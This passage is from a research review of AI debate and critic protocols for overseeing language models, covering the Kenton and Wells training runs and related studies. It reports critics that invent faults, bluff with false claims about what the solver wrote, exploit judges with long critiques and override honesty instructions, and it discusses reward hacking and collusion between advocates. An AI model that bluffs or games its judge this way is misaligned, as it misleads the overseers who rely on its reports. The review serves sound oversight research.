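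Competitive advocates often misrepresented the requirements and made overconfident claims. Consensus-seeking models repeated each other. When they started with different verdicts, which one prevailed had little to do with which was right.

The researchers offer a theory of why competition fails. If each advocate cares only about winning, there is an equilibrium in which their messages carry no information, and the judge then does no better than without a debate. They also prove that collaborative debate is never worse than competitive debate. But they compare the worst equilibrium of competition with the best equilibrium of collaboration, and they assume that collaborative advocates want to inform the judge. The proof therefore can't show that real models will collaborate when told to.

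The experiments are more useful, although their main score, F2, needs careful interpretation. It counts a missed error four times as heavily as a false alarm. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as advocates, collaborative debate averaged 83.5 over ten runs, consensus-seeking debate 82.1, the better model alone 81.0 and competitive debate 62.1. But about 62% of the responses were faulty, so a reviewer who rejected every response without reading it would score about 89.

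### Errors caught and sound work rejected

Chen and colleagues report scores in enough detail to calculate how many responses each procedure rejected. The table gives these counts for the mathematics task, in which GPT-4o-mini was the judge and Llama 3.1 70B was the other advocate. They reviewed 140 responses by GPT-4, 87 of them faulty, and 160 by the older Llama 2, 128 of them faulty.

| Share of responses that were faulty | Procedure | Faulty responses rejected | Sound responses rejected | Share of rejections that were mistaken | Correct verdicts |
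|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 of 87 | 44 of 53 | 34% | 67% |
| 62% | Collaborative debate | 87 of 87 | 48 of 53 | 36% | 66% |
| 62% | Competitive debate | 56 of 87 | 28 of 53 | 33% | 58% |
| 80% | GPT-4o-mini alone | 128 of 128 | 29 of 32 | 18% | 82% |
| 80% | Collaborative debate | 128 of 128 | 29 of 32 | 18% | 82% |
| 80% | Competitive debate | 103 of 128 | 20 of 32 | 16% | 72% |

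In both sets, collaborative debate caught every error but also rejected 91% of the sound responses. The share of its rejections that were mistaken fell from 36% to 18% because the second set contained fewer sound responses. A supervisor who checked only the rejections would think the reviewers had become more discerning.

On this task, competitive debate scored worse mainly because it rejected less often. On Youden's J, which doesn't depend on the share of responses that are faulty, competitive debate scored 0.12 and 0.18, while collaborative debate scored 0.09 both times. These differences are too small to favour either, and none of these procedures was much better than chance at telling sound problems from faulty ones.

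The same rates would do much more harm if most of the programs were sound. If 20 of 100 programs were faulty, collaborative debate would catch all 20 but also reject about 72 of the 80 sound ones. Competitive debate would catch about 13 of the faulty programs and reject 42 of the sound ones.

Competitive instructions did more harm relative to collaborative ones when one advocate was much stronger than the judge. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, judged 80% of the 140 GPT-4 responses correctly when it worked alone. When it debated GPT-4o-mini collaboratively, with GPT-4o-mini also serving as judge, 75% of the verdicts were correct. Under competitive instructions only 56% were, and the judge accepted 57 of the 87 faulty responses. Ordering advocates to take opposite sides can lead them to invent defences as easily as faults, because one of them always has to argue that the work is sound.

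### Debating verdicts on which both models agree

The collaborative procedure normally skips the debate when both models give the same first verdict. When Chen and colleagues applied the same rule to competitive debate, its scores rose but stayed below those of collaborative debate. Accepting an agreed verdict was therefore better than forcing a competitive debate over it, at least on these tasks and by this measure.

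Another of their experiments comes even closer to forced dissent. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated each other, so one copy presumably argued against its own verdict nearly every time. On the mathematics task, the scores imply that the copies' shared verdict was right on 94 of the 140 responses. The judge, a third copy, was right on 88 after a collaborative debate and 85 after a competitive one. On a task about whether factual questions can be answered, the shared verdict was right on 82 of 140 responses, and the judge was right on 67 after a competitive debate. A weaker judge, Mistral 7B, was right on 73, still fewer than if it had accepted the copies' shared verdict.

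This is direct evidence that forced dissent can lower accuracy when advocates agree, even when their agreement isn't very reliable. But the models are old and poor at these tasks, and the experiment didn't test what would happen if the judge knew that the advocates had agreed. Collaborative instructions seemed to limit the loss of accuracy on the mathematics task, perhaps because they allow an advocate that has to defend a false verdict to concede its opponent's valid points.

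### Critics that invent faults

OpenAI researchers studied fault-finding models before most of this work on debate. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic for code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of human contractors 63% of the time. But it also invented bugs, which the researchers warned could lead people to make mistakes they would have avoided without it.

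McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems their critic model reported. Longer lists of problems contained more real bugs but also more invented ones, so the best length depends on how much time a false alarm wastes and how much harm a missed bug does. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, which suggests that reviewers can filter out some false objections. These reviewers were programmers who could read the code. A judge who understands less of the work would presumably filter out fewer.

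Even critics that are free to agree sometimes invent faults. In the 2026 experiments with such critics, between 3% and 33% of objections were to correct answers. A critic that must always object would do much worse on good work, however carefully it looked for faults.

If critics were less confident about faults they had invented, a supervisor could use that to spot them. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in essay scoring. One model, the Constructor, argued for a range of scores, and another, the Auditor, had an incentive to find flaws in that argument. The researchers measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to its own words, and used another model to flag serious failures of reasoning.

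A useful measure of confidence should rank a failed argument below a sound one. In randomly chosen pairs, it did so 80% of the time for the Constructor but only 63% for the Auditor, compared with 50% for guessing. Keramati and colleagues did not count invented faults, and the two roles differ in more than the instruction to criticise. Still, a supervisor shouldn't assume that a fault-finder will sound unsure when its reasoning is bad.

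Assigned critics have done better in systems that grade text. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, reviews two such systems. In DEBATE, one model scores a text and another acts as devil's advocate against the score. In CourtEval, a critic attacks the score, a defender answers, and the original grader decides whether to revise it. Both matched human ratings of summaries and conversations more closely than earlier methods did. Unlike a judge who can only accept or reject a program, a grader can respond to a fair but minor objection by lowering a score slightly.

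### AI devil's advocates in human groups

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) studied groups of people who made decisions after receiving a recommendation from an AI system. A language model argued against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. The researchers found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation made groups better at following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. When AI advocates agree, this favours aiming the dissent at their shared answer rather than at whatever the judge currently believes.

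A language model can also speak for a member who is reluctant to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, 48 people worked in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. Counterarguments from an AI devil's advocate made the groups more satisfied with the process and the outcome, and the junior members benefited most. Greater satisfaction doesn't show that the groups' decisions were more accurate, though. The junior members also really held a different view, and a supervisor has no such view to draw on when both advocates agree.

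## What training does to an advocate's freedom to agree

A critic trained to win debates may stop agreeing even when its prompt allows it to. The critics that chose their own side in earlier experiments had not been trained this way, so little would have pushed them away from their instructions. When a developer rewards a critic based on verdicts, the critic's behaviour comes to depend on what those rewards favour.

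### What a critic earns by agreeing

In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, one model acts as both the solver, which writes solutions, and the critic, which comments on them. The solver's reward *r* is the share of the judge's eight votes that accept its answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

Suppose the critic reads a solution and finds nothing wrong with it. Let *a* be the share of votes the solution gets if the critic confirms it, and *b* the share if the critic objects. The critic's reward is 1 − *a* for confirming and 1 − *b* for objecting, so objecting earns more whenever it lowers the solution's share of votes at all. The solution's correctness affects this reward only through its effect on the judge.

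For example, a correct solution might get all eight votes after a confirmation and seven after a weak objection. The critic's reward is then 0 for confirming and 0.125 for objecting. The training procedure samples several critiques of the same solution and makes the better-rewarded kind more likely. If half of the critiques confirm the solution and half object, the model becomes slightly more likely to object.

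The judge model can't learn to ignore a critic that objects to everything, as human colleagues soon would, because the researchers keep it frozen (training never changes it) and it reads each debate with no memory of the others. Its instructions do warn it that the critic has orders to find flaws even in correct solutions. This warning may further lower the critic's reward for confirming a solution, since a judge that expects an attack should find a confirmation especially convincing.

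When the solution is wrong, the same reward favours the behaviour a supervisor wants. A critic that explains the mistake clearly might win six of the eight votes and receive 0.75, while one that doesn't mention it might receive 0.25. The reward therefore encourages the critic to find real faults, but gives it no reason to stay quiet when there are none.

### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its rewards instead of getting better at its task. This is a common problem in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a judge model supplies the rewards. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The trained model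 started slightly below that and soon passed it.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run, where they based the rewards on them.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| The known correct answers | 77.3% |

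Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and rewards based on the true answers. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together. They pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and had only one run with known answers.

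After the peak, the solver's accuracy fell without a critic, even as its rewards kept rising, but stayed near the peak with one. This difference matters more than those two percentage points because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

The researchers measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is one for a perfect judge and zero for one who tosses a coin. The judge who checked each program in the earlier scoring example would get 0.51. The coefficient declined steadily when the judge read only solutions, but held up for much longer when it also read critiques.

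A problem late in a run without a critic shows how a solver can win with a wrong answer. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, each on top of the last, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The solver reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, and that letter 9 then goes on top, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have already typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, not one, for a total of 704. The solver's answer included assurances that the logic was sound, and the judge repeated the reasoning and accepted it. A critic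 could have exposed the error by asking when letter 9 arrives.

### Two instructions and one behaviour

Kenton and colleagues gave their critics one of two prompts. In the first, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, described it as an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth, and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. In the second, they asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. They told a critic that found no mistake to show the judge which part most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct. A critic could still follow this prompt honestly, because it can recommend checking a step without claiming that the step is wrong.

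After training, the two kinds of critic behaved alike, attacking solutions and nitpicking. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later. The researchers conclude that the reward overrode the instruction, as one would expect from comparing 1 − *a* with 1 − *b*.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a critic's freedom to agree survives competitive training, but it is limited. Only one of the four pooled debate runs used the attacking prompt. The researchers used a partly automated analysis of the transcripts and describe the decline in concessions without giving rates, so it is unclear how quickly concessions disappeared or whether critics still made a few when a solution was obviously right. The researchers also played earlier and later versions against each other and found that the critic got better at winning during roughly the first quarter of training but showed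 no consistent progress after that.

A related test suggests that models keep following an instruction during training if doing so is rewarded. Solvers told to give wrong answers and hide the mistake began badly but learned to ignore the order, and reached about the same peak accuracy as solvers with ordinary instructions. Critics told to lead a weakened judge to the wrong verdict were still inventing errors late in training. A reward of 1 − *r* reinforces an order to invent errors in correct solutions and works against an order to confirm correct solutions.

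In the earlier experiments with free critics, the judge learned a good deal from which side a critic chose. The judge can't learn this from a critic that objects to nearly everything. Such a critic has in practice become a forced dissenter, even if its prompt still allows it to agree. The judge's warning that the critic has orders to find flaws doesn't match that prompt, but after training it describes both critics fairly well.

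### How unfair objections can help a solver learn

A critic that objects to correct solutions can still improve training, because the solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. In the made-up figures below, the first critic objects to every answer but lowers the reward more for wrong ones. The second has learned to argue successfully against almost any answer.

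| What the judge reads | Votes for right answers | Votes for wrong answers | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Solution and a critic that always attacks | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Solution and a critic that wins almost every time | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

The first critic triples the solver's incentive to answer correctly, even though the judge now rejects 15% of right answers instead of 5%. But it could make verdicts worse after training. If the trained solver is right 95% of the time, a judge with these error rates would be correct on 91% of questions after reading only the solution and on 84% after also reading the attack.

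In a post about their work, Kenton and colleagues say they care about the first of these effects. When they deploy the model, they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic and all later turns. They compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They would still consider the protocol to be working correctly if the critic lied, as long as the solver's answers were right.

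Some of the trained critics' objections were excellent. In one problem, three positive numbers had a product of one, and the solver's answer depended on their sum being about 3.62. The solver's method allowed that sum only if all three numbers were equal, but three equal numbers with a product of one add up to three. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the solver's value was impossible. The judge checked the claim and rejected the solution.

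In another debate, the solver correctly found both values of *x* that turn three logarithms into a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge went through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the solution. Other critics disputed the wording of a problem, for example by asking whether the numbers were real or complex. This sometimes won them a few votes, but rarely a majority.

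The judge was much easier to mislead when the researchers weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Critics then relied mainly on bluffs, including false claims about what the solver had written, and often won. Even so, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one, and longest when the solver could reply to the critique. Solvers also used emphatic and accusatory language in these replies. When replies were allowed, the solver trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained by the ordinary judge with the critic speaking last. Allowing a reply brought no benefit when the judge was at full strength.

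The solver and critic share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so some of what the critic learned may remain after the critic is discarded. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model rewarded for bad behaviour on one task may come to behave badly more widely. That worry seems to apply to a model rewarded for bluffing as a critic. They note that the two roles might interfere with each other's learning and that separate weights would double the memory needed. They measured the accuracy of the solver's answers but not its honesty in other settings.

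### Limits on the critic's words

The critic reads the solution before speaking, so it can tailor its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any attack in advance. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's comments grew much longer. The critic began to win on almost every problem, apparently because the judge treated longer comments as stronger, and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

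Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the length of the critic's private reasoning. Training was stable at all three limits, though critics were more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated. The researchers think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

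A short critique can name an input, such as "aabbb", on which a program fails. But a mistake that appears only when several distant parts of a program interact may take far more than 150 words to explain to a judge who doesn't know the code. If the critic can't fit the explanation in, the judge may have trouble telling a vague complaint about a subtle fault from a baseless one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the 150-word limit may stop the judge from catching subtle flaws. The limit also leaves the incentive to object unchanged, since a critic can object to a correct solution in fifty words.

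### Allowing a draw

A protocol could let advocates agree by allowing a draw. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs, which did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. They report this in part of one sentence and don't say who could declare a draw, how it was rewarded or how often it happened, so the result is weak evidence against draws in general.

The reward for a draw matters because the two sides' rewards in this game always add up to one. If a draw gives each side 0.5, the critic should offer one whenever it expects the solution to win more than half of the judge's votes. It would offer a draw for a right answer that would have won all eight votes, but also for a wrong answer that would have won six. Both answers then earn the solver 0.5, so the solver gains nothing from being right rather than merely convincing. If a draw gives the solver the full point,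 the critic gets nothing and has no reason to offer one. As long as the total is fixed, any reward for the critic's agreement comes out of the solver's reward for a good answer. Elasky and colleagues have proposed mixed rewards that avoid a fixed total, but nobody has yet reported a training run that uses them.

### Other attempts to train debaters

The first attempts to train models to debate assigned each model a side, so the advocates had no freedom to agree. One researcher's attempt in 2023 failed, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported a success in 2024 in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions,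 up from 31% for the starting version, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points.

The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Consultants trained without an opponent quoted less and repeated themselves more, and their judges became no more accurate. Yet the researchers found little sign that rebuttals influenced the verdicts, which were just as accurate in single-round debates, where neither side could answer the other. Competition may therefore have helped by rewarding better evidence, which advocates can provide without finding fault with each other.

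Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in 2026, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Wells and colleagues had considered letting two advocates each propose an answer, but the advocates often arrived at essentially the same solution and either agreed or argued over trivial details. A critic assigned to evaluate someone else's solution produced more disagreement.

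It also produced a lot of empty criticism. The critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the version with two critic turns, some critics first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in their final turn, when the solver could no longer reply, so their initial agreement was worthless as evidence. The solver's accuracy still rose, perhaps because the judge rejected better solutions slightly less often than worse ones.

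Kenton and colleagues say a key difference between the two set-ups is that the other group's model could already solve most of its problems and spot most mistakes before training. They think this led that group to weaken the model by limiting how long it could reason. A critic in that position may have had little left to learn except persuasion, but the experiments also differed in their models, judges and length limits, so the cause of the different results is uncertain. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still described the exploitation of judges as an open problem for debate training.

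Training the critic may not be necessary. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many outputs from a model and favouring those that a weaker judge scored highest. They generated fifty solutions to each question and fifty critiques of each solution, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 28 questions in their main experiments covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

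On the programming questions, favouring the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critic, but not when there was one. The researchers then favoured the critiques that lowered a solution's score the most, which made almost no difference to accuracy on average. They regard this result as inconclusive because their method can't detect small effects.

This kind of selection would quickly remove agreement. Suppose a critic confirms a solution in 80% of its attempts, and every objection damages the solution more than any confirmation does. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques leaves a confirmation only if all ten are confirmations, which happens about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The chosen critique is therefore an objection about nine times out of ten, although the model hasn't changed.

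If an untrained critic works just as well, a developer could train only the solver and leave the critic as free to agree as before. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no improvement over having no critic. One possible explanation is that over a long training run, a solver can learn weaknesses in a fixed critic that recur from question to question. Gould and colleagues chose the best outputs separately for each question, so their method could not reveal this effect.

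### Paying a critic for being right

A developer with an answer key can reward a critic for agreeing when agreement is justified. Kenton and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with a frozen solver.

| What the critic earns | When the solution is right | When the solution is wrong | Needs known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate reward | Share of votes to reject | Share of votes to reject | No |
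| Reward for persuading the judge of the truth | Share of votes to accept | Share of votes to reject | Yes |
| Reward for its own verdict | 1 for supporting it, 0 for objecting | 0 for supporting it, 1 for objecting | Yes |

Critics rewarded for their own verdicts learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. So the model can learn to recognise a good solution, but the debate reward does little to encourage it to say so. Critics rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or changed its verdict too rarely. A critic that agrees for good reasons is of limited use if the judge doesn't respond to those reasons.

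Small details of a reward can make a critic too agreeable or too aggressive. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics whose comments another model used to revise its answers to school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the critic for a correct revised answer, it became too cautious, protecting right answers but leaving too many wrong ones uncorrected. When they instead gave 1 point for a wrong answer that became right and 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, critics became too aggressive and caused the other model to abandon right answers.

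The second result follows from the rewards. Suppose the other model changes its answer only after an objection, and then fixes a wrong answer half the time and abandons a right one half the time. If the critic assigns probability *c* to an answer being right, confirming it earns 0.2*c* and objecting earns 0.1*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*). Objecting earns more when *c* is below 83%. If a right final answer earned the same reward whether or not the initial answer was right, objecting would earn more only when *c* was below 50%.

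Xi and colleagues solved the problem by first rewarding the critic directly for correct verdicts, and only then for useful comments. Its judgment improved on both right and wrong answers. *MADA-RL* (2026), a method for training small models that work in groups, bases the critic's reward mainly on twice the difference between its own score and the average score of the models that answered first. If a right answer scores one and a wrong answer zero, a critic that corrects a unanimous mistake gets +2, the most this formula can give. When the others are all right, it gets 0 for agreeing and −2 for contradicting them.

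All these rules depend on known answers, and a developer who has those can train the solver on them directly. It is more interesting to train a critic on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them. Xi and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy by 9.0% on the kinds of task they trained on and by 5.7% on others, so some of the skill carries over. But their critics were still trained on tasks with clear right answers, which are very different from judging a research plan.

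When the correct answers aren't known, the developer has to let the judge decide whether agreement was justified. If training rewards both advocates when the judge accepts their shared answer, they can benefit from colluding. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They expect competitive training to work best on models that don't yet collude, because it discourages them from starting. A developer who removes the competition to get more honest agreement also loses this safeguard against collusion.

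In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study advocates who don't know in advance how the judge decides and must learn from its verdicts which answers are right. They prove that on some problems, opposed advocates can never learn this, while cooperating advocates can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. When the advocates cooperate, the second one still raises counterarguments, but chooses them to lead the judge to the right conclusion instead of to win.

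The proof assumes that the advocates share that aim, which a supervisor can't take for granted. Cooperation doesn't make up for a bad judge either. Lechner and colleagues describe problems on which advocates need make only *d* mistakes if every verdict is correct, but must make a number proportional to *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning, where a label shows the learner the answer after each attempt, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. Advocates who learn from a judge's verdicts may therefore keep making mistakes more often than the judge does, even when both are trying to help.
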